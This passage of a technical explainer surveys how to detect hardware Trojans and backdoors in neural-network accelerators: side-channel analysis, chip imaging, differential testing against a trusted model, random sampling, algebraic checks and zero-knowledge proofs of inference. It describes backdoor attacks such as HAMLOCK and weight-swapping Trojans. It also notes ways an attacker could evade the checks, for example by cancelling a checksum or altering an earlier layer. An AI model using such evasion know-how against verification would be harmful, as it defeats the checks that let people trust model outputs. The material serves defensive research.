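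The test was also easier than checking a chip from an unknown supplier. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate detector for each Trojan and tested it on other traces from the same experiment, so a defender would first need an example of that Trojan. The dataset used one FPGA per benchmark, so it contained no natural variation between chips. When the researchers added artificial variation, accuracy for dormant Trojans fell to 88.71% with the variation set to 5% and to 80.42% with it set to 20%.

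#### Working without a trusted chip

Both detectors need clean circuits for training. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) tries to avoid this requirement. The method records a chip's electromagnetic emissions, cuts the recording into time windows of several lengths, and counts how many groups the measurements fall into at each length. The count changed a lot with window length in a clean encryption circuit, but stayed close to three for mid-length windows in one with an always-active Trojan, because the Trojan's constant signal dominated the recording.

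They showed this on one encryption circuit and set no fixed limit for how steady the count must be, so a buyer with a single chip would not know what threshold to use. An accelerator that repeats the same calculation thousands of times might also produce a steady count without a Trojan. The method does not cover Trojans that wait for a trigger, although the weight-swapping chip might count as always active once someone has loaded its weights.

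### Photographing the circuit

Imaging can detect a Trojan even while it is inactive. A laboratory grinds and etches a chip down to the layer it wants to inspect, photographs that layer with a scanning electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. The laboratory compares the standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a small operation, such as inverting a bit.

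The best-known test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner and colleagues in Bochum and Louvain. They used genuine chips from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean smaller circuits. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one team member secretly changed the layout files and the others searched for places where chip and layout differed. They found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

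False alarms occurred about once per 3,000 cells, few enough for an analyst to check each one by eye. The misses were harder to interpret because either poor images or the cells themselves could have caused them.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, returned to the same pictures to find out. They located the vias, which are vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and built an average pattern for each type of cell from up to 50 examples. If *A* and *B* are the via patterns of two cell types, their similarity is

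*s* = (number of vias that match) / (number of different vias in *A* and *B* together)

A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. The new detector flags a cell when another type's pattern fits it clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the layout. The table compares the two methods on the 24 changes that replaced one cell with another, six in each generation.

| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
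|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found the three changes that the old one had missed. According to the paper's introduction, it also reduced false alarms in three of the four generations, but the table shows a reduction in only two. The 65-nanometre pictures contained bright marks that the software mistook for vias.

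#### Cells that look the same

Better software cannot solve the whole problem, because some cells with different functions have identical via patterns. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre library and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. Most pair a cell with its logical opposite, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. The changes in the 2023 test did not specifically exploit such pairs, so its detection rate is weak evidence of how often an attacker who does would be caught.

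Dorschel and colleagues redesigned a small processor on paper to show the danger. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, without requiring any change to the layout's wiring.

A designer can forbid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, so that an attacker has no look-alike to replace. In the 28-nanometre processor, the overhead was small, at 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

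#### What imaging could find in a joint attack

HAMLOCK should be easier to see than these swaps if the foundry adds it. It needs comparators for its trigger circuit and a connection from an early neuron to a logit, so the foundry would have to put extra cells where the designer's layout has none. The Trojan's small size, 0.1% or 0.003% of the chip, does not hide it, because the comparison checks every cell separately. An attack made only of look-alike swaps could not add the connection, because such swaps leave the wiring unchanged.

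Imaging can still miss some changes. The pictures from the 2023 study show the lowest layers of the chip, so they would miss a change made only to the wires above. A foundry can also alter how a transistor behaves by changing the atoms mixed into its silicon, and ordinary electron-microscope pictures may not reveal this.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the laboratory never examines the chips that go into products. If a share *f* of the chips contains the Trojan, the 3/*p* rule applies again, and a laboratory needs about 3/*f* samples for a 95% chance of including an altered one, or about 300 chips if one in a hundred is altered. Altering only some chips is harder for the attacker, though, because chips made from the same masks normally share the same layout. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that it has so far needed a synchrotron (a large particle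 accelerator) and that infrared imaging shows too little detail.

### FPGAs and dishonest layouts

Pictures of an FPGA show the blank circuit that every buyer of that model receives. The accelerator exists only in the configuration that the FPGA loads, so a chip with FINN-Tro looks the same as one without it. The same is true of the FPGA on which Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated their attack. Imaging could reveal a Trojan that the manufacturer built into the FPGA itself, and Amgain and colleagues cite an earlier report of a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA. To find a Trojan in the accelerator, an inspector would need the configuration file, which is usually encrypted.

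Imaging an ASIC leaves a similar gap. Images could show the memory that holds the substitute weights in Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan, and the circuit that loads them, but not weights that are loaded years after manufacture. They also would not show HAMLOCK's edited weights if the chip loads its model from memory.

Comparing images of the chip with its layout will also miss a Trojan that a dishonest designer put in the layout, because the foundry will reproduce it and every cell will match. The other tests have the same weakness, because all chips of that design use the same extra power, and the outputs predicted from a netlist that contains the Trojan will match the chip's.

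A reference chip can be compromised further back in the supply chain. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes Trojans inside the standard-cell library, which many designers use to build their chips. Every chip built with an infected cell contains the Trojan, including any the designer keeps as a trusted reference. The infected cells had nearly the same timing and power use as versions with the Trojan deactivated, so measuring timing and power would hardly help to detect it.

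Warnecke and colleagues see reverse engineering as the only option when no trusted layout exists. The inspector would have to photograph the wiring layers as well as the cells, reconstruct the netlist from the pictures, and work out what each part does. The inspector could then run some of the design-file checks on the reconstructed netlist without the supplier's cooperation.

Searching a finished chip for malicious circuitry is a large task, since the chips in the 2023 study contained several hundred thousand cells in about two square millimetres. Knowing what joint attacks look like would narrow the search to places such as the wires into each logit for HAMLOCK and the load engine for the weight-swapping Trojan.

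## Comparing the chip's answers with a trusted copy of the model

In the strictest form of joint attack, the altered chip and a trusted chip running the same model give different answers for pictures with the sticker. A defender can therefore look for these differences without knowing anything about the circuit or the sticker. Engineers call this differential testing.

### How the check works

The defender first needs a trusted copy of the quantised model on independent hardware, such as an ordinary processor from another supplier. The original 32-bit model is a poor substitute. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) compared 8-bit versions of two image classifiers with their 32-bit originals on 500 photographs. The predicted class differed for 8.0% of photographs with one classifier and 6.8% with the other. At those rates,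 checking 30 camera pictures a second against the 32-bit model would cause about two false alarms every second.

The device then saves the picture that went into the chip and the answer that came out. It should save the picture after scaling, so that both copies of the model start from the same numbers. The trusted copy processes the saved picture, and a program compares its answer with the chip's.

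Comparing all the logits reveals more than the easy check of comparing only the predicted class. It also shows the small shifts that the weight-swapping chip of Warnecke and colleagues causes on ordinary pictures.

The program can also check a single layer. The DPU, the accelerator in the traffic-sign example, writes each layer's results to shared memory, so software can take the recorded input to one layer, recompute that layer alone and compare its result with the DPU's. This takes very little computation for the last layer, where Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan swaps the weights and HAMLOCK changes a logit. In the traffic-sign reader, that layer takes about 44,000 multiplications, while the whole network takes more than 10 billion, so an ordinary processor could recheck the last layer for every picture.

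An attacker who expected this could change an earlier layer instead. The method also fails on accelerators that pass results directly from one layer's circuit to the next, as FINN's do, because the values in between never reach software.

### How much difference to allow

Honest hardware can give slightly different numbers, so the defender has to set a tolerance. Let *z* be the logits from the trusted copy, *ẑ* the logits from the chip, and ε the largest difference that rounding can cause. The program raises an alarm if

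|*ẑ*꜀ − *z*꜀| > ε  for any class *c*

Rounding can also change the predicted class from *y* to *t*, but only if the trusted copy's two logits were already close:

*z*ᵧ − *z*ₜ ≤ 2ε

The defender can therefore ignore a changed prediction when the trusted copy's top two scores were nearly equal. If the trusted copy scored "stop sign" far above every other label, rounding cannot explain a different answer from the chip.

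On chips that calculate with integers, ε can sometimes be zero. An 8-bit chip normally adds its products into a 32-bit total, which is exact whatever order the products are added in. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights against flipped bits, reports that two integer accelerators reproduced the reference logits exactly for all 100 test images. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one quantised network on several processors and accelerators and found that exact agreement is less certain between unrelated chips.

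| What the researchers compared | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integer accelerators and their reference (*SANAI*) | 100 | All logits identical |
| Two Arm processor designs, two 8-bit networks (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra) | 500 per network | All outputs identical |
| One Arm processor with two software libraries, 32-bit network (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra) | 1,000 | All outputs different, all classes the same |
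| Two processors with the same integer routines (Shin) | 1,000 | Same class for all 1,000 |
| Processors or a GPU with different integer routines (Shin) | 1,000 per pair | Same class for 958 to 965 |
| A processor and an accelerator that needs its own quantisation (Shin) | 1,000 | Same class for 939 |

Shin traces most of the disagreement to the step after the addition, when chips scale the 32-bit total and round it to 8 bits in different ways. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point to another cause on some x86 processors, which first add pairs of products in 16 bits. The largest number that format can hold is 32,767, so a sum such as 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 is cut off at that limit, and the result depends on how the processor pairs the numbers.

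Shin found that two Arm processors, a Cortex-A53 and a Cortex-A76, predicted different classes for 35 of 1,000 pictures, but Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra got identical outputs from the same two designs. Shin's network was much larger. A defender should measure ε on their own model and hardware instead of relying on either result.

#### Imitating the chip's rounding

A defender can avoid the problem with software that rounds exactly as the chip does. This is possible even for GPUs, where rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia GPU. The program must be given the hardware, the software versions and the number of inputs the GPU processes at once. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that a verifier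 can require exact equality when the hardware and software are fixed, but needs statistical tests when they vary.

A buyer could need the accelerator vendor's help to build the trusted copy used to check that vendor's chip, and the vendor may not provide the necessary details. In Shin's study, a Qualcomm chip ignored the quantisation settings that came with the model, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. The compiler for a DEEPX chip rejected a model that came with such settings. Both chips worked properly only with their own vendor's quantisation.

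The check still works even if the vendor supplies HAMLOCK's edited model as the reference, because on trusted hardware this model still recognises a stop sign with the sticker. To avoid a mismatch, the vendor would have to supply a model that makes the wrong prediction by itself. That model would contain a complete backdoor, which a model scanner could look for.

#### When exact agreement is impossible

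Without exact agreement, the defender needs the smallest tolerance that honest hardware can meet. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation in the network instead of one for the final answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which recomputes parts of a model to check a provider's work, measures the relative error

‖*ẑ* − *z*‖₂ / ‖*z*‖₂

on the activations. The error grew with the number of layers recomputed in one go, because each layer adds its own rounding. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, it was large enough to leave attackers room to cheat. Starting again from the chip's recorded values at every layer keeps the error small.

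A loose tolerance would do little to hide HAMLOCK, because its payload circuit adds a value 1.1 times the largest logit that Amgain and colleagues saw on a small set of clean pictures, far more than rounding could cause. It would do more to hide the weight-swapping chip, whose output shifts on ordinary pictures may be small enough to pass as rounding.

### Why two chips can agree on the wrong answer

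Many safety-critical devices already compare two calculations. In a lockstep design, two copies of the same circuit carry out the same steps, and a comparator raises an alarm if their results differ. This works well against random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, because the same error is unlikely to occur in both copies.

*RedMulE-FT* (2025) reports how much larger protection makes a circuit that multiplies matrices, the main task of an accelerator. Adding only error-correcting codes and checks on the data made the circuit 2.3% larger. Full protection made it 25.2% larger, although the percentage would be lower in a bigger circuit. The user can double the speed by switching the redundancy off. If the comparator finds an error, the circuit stops, reloads its instructions and repeats the whole calculation.

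None of this helps if both copies contain the same Trojan. HAMLOCK's circuit would respond to the sticker in both, the comparator would receive two identical wrong answers, and repeating the calculation would produce them again. Adding a third chip and taking a majority vote could make things worse, since two altered chips would outvote an unaltered one.

Two chips with the same altered design give different answers to the same picture only if something else differs between them. The attacker may have loaded substitute weights into only one chip, or the chips may have counters, like those in Ahmed and colleagues' FINN-Tro attack, that started at different times.

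Even clean copies can agree on a wrong answer if they share a part that the attacker controls. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan swaps the weights before the calculation begins, so two unaltered compute engines behind one altered load engine would both use the false weights. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes an accelerator called Aphelios, which reduces the overhead of redundancy by recomputing only the most significant output neurons on a second, smaller array of arithmetic units. This check might expose HAMLOCK, because the payload circuit makes the attacker's logit the largest and therefore an obvious one to recompute. It would not expose swapped weights if both arrays received them from the same place.

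#### Using different designs

Diverse redundancy uses two chips with different designs, preferably from different suppliers and foundries, so an attacker would have to alter both. The defender should check for shared parts, because two apparently unrelated chips may contain the same ready-made block or standard-cell library.

However, different chips also round differently. Shin warns that this undermines the redundant computers in cars, where designers choose different hardware so that the units will not share a fault. At the rates Shin measured, two untampered units would predict different classes for 35 to 42 of every 1,000 pictures, or about one false alarm a second for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Shin also tried a published remedy, which restricts the scaling factors to powers of two, but it reduced agreement between an x86 and an Arm processor from 958 of 1,000 pictures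 to 919 or 869, depending on how the factors were rounded.

The rule about close logits should remove many of these alarms. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared 8-bit and 32-bit versions of a small network, the average confidence was 0.42 for pictures with different predictions and 0.83 for all pictures. Most differences that no attack caused would therefore involve pictures the network has low confidence in, while an attacker usually wants to change the answer for a clear picture, such as one of a stop sign.

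### Checking a sample

Warnecke and colleagues object that monitoring activations defeats the purpose of hardware acceleration, and the same objection applies to rerunning every picture on an ordinary processor. In one of Shin's tests, an Arm processor ran an object detector on 8.01 pictures a second, while the accelerator attached to it managed 91.51, so the processor could recheck at most about 9% of the accelerator's work. A second accelerator would keep up, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) notes that redundant processors reduce power efficiency. According to Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, protection of this kind takes more resources than small devices have.

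The defender can check a random sample instead. If the trusted copy checks a share *q* of all pictures, and the chip gives the wrong answer *k* times, the chance of catching at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

| Share checked | 1 wrong answer | 10 wrong answers | 100 wrong answers | 300 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
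| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who uses the sticker often or against many devices, because each wrong answer across the fleet is another chance to detect the attack. It offers little protection against an attacker who needs to fool one face recogniser once. To have a 95% chance of catching a single wrong answer, the defender would have to check 95% of the pictures.

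The defender must choose which pictures to check at random, and the chip must have no information about which ones will be checked. Otherwise the Trojan could stay inactive for those pictures. The simplest precaution is to choose them after the chip has given its answers.

#### Checking later or straight away

A car could store its sample and send it to a trusted computer at the end of the day. The traffic-sign reader's pictures take up 120,000 bytes each, so a 1% sample from a camera taking 30 pictures a second comes to about 130 megabytes an hour. That is little data to store and send, but the check finds the attack only after the car has misread the sign.

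Video makes a faster check possible because a sign stays in view for many pictures. If a car sees a stop sign for three seconds, its camera takes 90 pictures of it, and even a 1% sample has a 60% chance of including one of them. The Arm processor in Shin's test could check about 27% of the camera's pictures if it worked at full capacity, which would leave no time for its other work. If it chose them at random, it would have about a 99% chance of checking at least one of the 15 pictures from half a second of video.

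#### Using a smaller model as the checker

A smaller network on the ordinary processor could check every picture, but it would raise too many false alarms to be relied on alone. The 8-bit and 32-bit versions of the same network disagreed on 6.8% to 8.0% of photographs, and a smaller network would probably disagree with the chip more often. It could still help choose which pictures the full trusted copy should check. If the small network labels a picture as a stop sign and the chip labels it as a speed-limit sign, that picture is more worth checking than one chosen at random. Algebraic checks can also save work by testing a large multiplication without repeating it.

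### What the check would find

The table shows how many pictures the chip would have to process before a 1% sample had a 95% chance of revealing each attack, assuming the chip and the trusted copy otherwise agree exactly.

| Attack | Comparing classes | Comparing logits |
|---|---|---|
| Model-only backdoor | Never | Never |
| Hu-Fu, with the switch on | About 1,600 ordinary pictures | About 300 ordinary pictures |
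| Warnecke and colleagues, with the weights loaded | About 380 pictures with the sticker | About 300 pictures of any kind, or more if rounding hides some shifts |
| HAMLOCK | 300 to 320 pictures with the sticker | 300 to 320 pictures with the sticker |

The check misses a model-only backdoor because the trusted copy contains the same backdoor and makes the same wrong prediction.

Hu-Fu is the easiest to find. The figure for comparing classes comes from the version that swaps airplanes and cars, and assumes that each makes up a tenth of the pictures, as in CIFAR-10. Comparing logits is faster because the switch changes the scores for almost every picture. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would produce 300 in ten seconds. Li and colleagues also propose a version in which the switch only makes the network slightly less accurate, which they achieve by ending part of the training early. A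 user would hardly notice, but comparing logits would still reveal the difference.

Comparing logits can expose Warnecke and colleagues' chip before anyone uses the sticker, but it exposes HAMLOCK only after the attack has begun. These results apply to a device in use, and a new chip with any of these Trojans could pass the same comparison.

### What to do about a mismatch

When the chip and the trusted copy disagree about a road sign, a car has to respond within a fraction of a second, so it needs a rule set in advance. It could use the trusted copy's answer, or treat the sign as unknown and slow down. If the comparison is instead between two equally trusted chips, only the second option makes sense, because a mismatch does not show which chip is wrong.

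The owner then has to find out whether the cause was sabotage. Accelerators also suffer from silent data corruption, where they produce wrong results without any error message. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) names cosmic rays as the main cause and also lists temperature, voltage and ageing.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) showed how closely such an error can resemble an attack. They aimed a proton beam at an FPGA board that was repeatedly classifying ten CIFAR-10 images. The board stopped working properly seven times, and twice it gave wrong answers while appearing to run normally. In the longer of these two events, it classified 61 images correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird. The answers arrived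 at the usual speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload of the FPGA's configuration. Checking 1% of the answers would have had a 32% chance of catching this event, and checking 10% a 98% chance.

Amgain and colleagues warn that a HAMLOCK attack could pass for a random hardware glitch. An owner who has saved the picture can test this by running it again:

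1. On the same chip. If the answer is now right, a passing fault is the likeliest cause.
2. On the same chip after a full reset. If the error disappears only now, something had corrupted the chip's memory or configuration. On an FPGA, the owner should first save the configuration and compare its checksum with the approved one, because a reload could also erase an attacker's substitute weights.
3. On another chip of the same design. If only the first chip is wrong, it may be damaged, or someone may have tampered with that one device. If both are wrong, the fault is in the design or in something else they share.

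The basic version of HAMLOCK would fail all three tests because it responds to the same picture the same way every time. A version that also required a certain date or number of predictions to activate could give the right answer on the second attempt and look like a temporary fault.

#### Finding the backdoor behind the mismatch

As Warnecke and colleagues warn, a mismatch does not identify the backdoor or its trigger. The owner can stop using the chip without knowing either. Identifying them matters more for proving sabotage or warning other owners, and the saved pictures could help with that.

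If the mismatch occurred on a picture containing the trigger sticker, the owner should be able to find the sticker by covering one part of the picture at a time and running each version on the chip. The wrong answer will disappear when the sticker is covered.

With the weight-swapping chip, the owner may be able to work out the weight changes from ordinary pictures. The attacker's logit shifts by the sum of each weight change δⱼ times its activation *a*ⱼ. The trusted copy supplies the activations, and the comparison supplies the shift, so each picture gives one linear equation for the unknown changes. The last layer of the traffic-sign reader has 1,024 inputs for each class, so about 1,024 sufficiently varied pictures would determine all the changes if the chip reported exact logits. The owner could then add the changes to the model file and search the result for a sticker with an ordinary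 scanner such as Neural Cleanse. Rounding to 8 bits would make the equations inexact, so the owner would need more pictures and might recover only the largest changes.

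## Checking the arithmetic with algebraic and cryptographic proofs

Rerunning the network on every picture would require a trusted processor to do as much arithmetic as the accelerator. A much slower trusted processor can still check the accelerator's results, because most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes far less arithmetic than computing it.

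### Freivalds' test

Suppose an untrusted chip receives two matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* as their product. In a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the checker picks a random vector *r* and compares the two sides of

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Because of the brackets, the checker first multiplies *B* by *r*, which gives a vector, and then multiplies *A* by that vector, so it never multiplies two matrices. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the three matrix-vector products take 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for computing *AB* in the ordinary way. With 1,000 rows and columns, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

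For a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but an altered chip returns 51 in place of 50. If the checker picks *r* = (2, 3), then

*Br* = (28, 38)
*A*(*Br*) = (104, 236)
*Cr* = (104, 239)

The second entries differ by 3, so the checker rejects the result. This difference is the chip's error of 1 multiplied by the second entry of *r*, so the test would have missed the error only if that entry of *r* had been zero.

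The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let *D* = *C* − *AB*. If *C* is wrong, some row of *D* has an entry *d*ⱼ that is not zero, and the test can pass only if

*d*ⱼ*r*ⱼ = −Σ *d*ₖ*r*ₖ  over all *k* other than *j*

Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one value of *r*ⱼ satisfies this equation. If the checker draws each entry from a set of |*S*| values, it misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/|*S*|, and *k* independent repetitions reduce this to 1/|*S*|ᵏ. A correct product always passes. The bound does not depend on the size or purpose of the error, so it holds even if a Trojan changes only one number. However, the chip must have no information about *r* when it returns *C*, or it could introduce an error that cancels out.

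#### Checksums

A simpler version, algorithm-based fault tolerance, sets every entry of *r* to 1, so *Cr* lists the row sums of *C*. In the example, the second row adds up to 94 instead of 93. Adding up the columns as well gives 73 instead of 72 for the second column. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and second column, and a circuit can correct it.

Checksums work well against random faults, but an attacker can plan around them. One version of FINN-Tro, the attack by Ahmed and colleagues, swaps the logits of two classes. This leaves their sum unchanged, so a row checksum on the last layer would pass. With a random vector, swapping the logits *z*ₐ and *z*_b changes the result by

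(*z*ₐ − *z*_b)(*r*_b − *r*ₐ)

which is zero only if the two logits or the two random numbers happen to be equal. HAMLOCK, as published by Amgain and colleagues, raises one logit and would fail a checksum, but an attacker could lower another logit by the same amount.

The checker also needs to calculate the checksum of the weights itself, from a trusted model file. If the accelerator adds up the weights in its own buffer, the Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues has already replaced them, and the sums will agree.

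### Slalom and single pictures

Freivalds' test saves nothing if *B* is a single vector, because the checker could then compute the product itself with the same effort. This happens whenever a fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, processes one picture at a time. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, got around this by using the fact that the weights do not change during inference. Let *x* be a layer's input, *W* its weights and *y* the output that the chip returns. The checker picks a secret random vector *s*, calculates *s̃* = *Ws* once in advance, and then tests each picture with

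*y*·*s* = *x*·*s̃*

The check takes one multiplication for each input and one for each output. The last layer of the traffic-sign reader has 1,024 inputs and 43 outputs, so checking it would take 1,067 multiplications instead of the roughly 44,000 needed to recompute the layer. The check saves more on convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture. For a convolutional layer with three-by-three filters, 256 output channels and as many outputs as inputs, the layer itself takes 1,152 times as many multiplications as the check.

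Slalom's trusted part was an enclave, an isolated area of an Intel processor that other software should not be able to read or alter. The untrusted part was an Nvidia graphics card. The card computed each layer's matrix product and returned it to the enclave, which checked the result, applied the activation function, and sent the activations back as the next layer's input. For VGG-16, activation functions and similar steps made up only about 1.5% of the computation.

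Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer, with random numbers from a set of about a million. In a 50-layer network, a wrong result from a malicious card would have less than one chance in 22 billion of passing the checks. Compared with running everything in the enclave, Slalom processed 20.3 times as many images per second with VGG-16 and 3.6 to 6.4 times as many with MobileNet, which does little arithmetic per layer, so moving that work to the card saves less.

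These gains are far smaller than one would expect from the count of multiplications, partly because the two processors must exchange data after every layer. For VGG-16, they exchange more than 50 megabytes per picture, or 1.5 gigabytes a second for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Tramèr and Boneh report that the unprotected graphics card is at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even in the best case Slalom kept only about 40% of the card's speed.

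#### Checking without a secret

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that reusing *s* for many pictures slowly leaks information about it. Its checker picks a new vector each time, with zeros in all but a few places, so it has to examine only a few outputs. On its own, this would be a poor defence against HAMLOCK, because a checker that examined ten of ImageNet's 1,000 logits would have a 1% chance of including the one that the Trojan raised.

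Maverick therefore applies an error-correcting code, which spreads an error in one output over many entries of a longer list, so a few entries picked at random are likely to include a wrong one. Encoding the weights takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and anyone can check the result because it contains no secrets.

With this method, a laptop without a graphics card used Llama 4, a language model with 400 billion parameters, on an untrusted server at 7 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The laptop could not have run the model on its own, but it still computed the activation functions and other nonlinear steps itself.

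### Why activations and rounding complicate the check

Freivalds' test works because matrix multiplication is linear, so a random combination of the outputs equals the same combination of the calculations behind them. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not linear. For example, applying it to −3 and 5 separately and adding the results gives 5, but applying it to their sum gives 2.

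Rounding causes the same trouble, because the simple test works on an 8-bit accelerator's 32-bit totals but not on the rounded results. An owner therefore cannot add Slalom's check to a finished chip that writes out only 8-bit results. A designer could make the chip write out the totals as well, but they take up four times as much space as the 8-bit results.

The checker would need a tolerance on floating-point hardware, as it does when comparing logits. Slalom avoids this by multiplying weights and inputs by 256 and rounding them to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It then checks the arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*.

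A check on remainders alone would miss a payload circuit that added exactly *p* to a logit, which could still change the prediction. The checker must therefore also confirm that every value lies in the range the network can produce. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives such bounds for every step of a language model. The bounds are tight, because a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2²⁹ and Solberg's prime is just under 2³¹.

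### SafetyNets and the sum-check protocol

A verifier can avoid handling every layer's output if the untrusted processor also supplies a proof. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was the first such system for neural networks. It uses the sum-check protocol, which lets the verifier confirm a long sum without adding up its terms.

Adding up the values of the formula *g*(*u*, *v*) = 2*u* + 3*v* + *uv* for all four ways of setting *u* and *v* to 0 or 1 gives 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 12.

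1. The verifier asks for the sum over *v* alone, as a formula in *u*. The correct formula is *h*(*u*) = 5*u* + 3, but *h*(0) + *h*(1) is 11. To support the claim of 12, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 6*u* + 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, such as 7, and puts it in place of *u*. The false formula gives 45, and the correct one gives 38. The prover now has to defend 45 as the value of *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1).
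3. The same step for *v* leaves a single value of *g*, which the verifier can calculate and compare.

The prover escapes detection only if the false and correct formulas agree at the random number, which here happens only when *u* = 0. A sum with a million terms needs about 20 rounds, because each round removes one variable and 20 variables cover about a million combinations.

SafetyNets writes each matrix product as a sum of this kind and works backwards from the logits to the picture. The proof for each layer turns a claim about the layer's output into a claim about its input, and the verifier can check the last claim against the picture it sent. In tests on networks with three and four layers, verification was 8 to 80 times faster than running the network, and producing the proof added less than 5% to the server's work.

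However, the networks had to use activation functions that square their input instead of ReLU, and pooling layers that add up neighbouring values instead of taking the largest. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) later adapted the sum-check approach to ReLU and to matrix products followed by rounding, which brings it closer to the networks that accelerators run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

In Slalom and SafetyNets, the verifier has the weights, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier who does not. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model in exact integer arithmetic and proves that it computed every step correctly. For each matrix product, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists three conditions: the input must be the previous step's output, the product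 must be right, and the weights must match the commitment. Nonlinear steps usually become lookups in a table of permitted input-output pairs. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups.

Progress has been fast. According to Solberg's summary of earlier work, the 2024 system zkLLM produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026.

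Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg tested another system, Sable, on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters.

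| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one graphics card | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| Work compared with ordinary fast inference | 72 to 94 times | About 90 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
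| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve's speed comes from processing many requests together. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for proving a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

These methods aren't specific to language, but their overhead is a serious problem for a device that has to react quickly. An accelerator that can just keep up with 30 pictures a second takes about 33 milliseconds per picture. Sable's overhead is 50 times the running time of its own integer version of the model. At that overhead, a prover as fast as the accelerator would need 1.7 seconds per picture, and the car would have passed the sign by then. A faster method records the calculation, commits to the record and proves only random parts of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic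 Proofs of Inference*, used it to cut proving times for ResNet-18 and a language model from minutes to milliseconds. Like checking a random sample of pictures, it can miss a single altered value.

An owner who has the model file has little reason to use a proof, since rerunning the model on trusted hardware takes only one extra inference, rather than the equivalent of 50 or more for a proof. Proofs are more useful when the supplier keeps the weights secret, as a medical-imaging provider might, or when an outside investigator wants to check an answer later.

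#### The proved model must be the model in use

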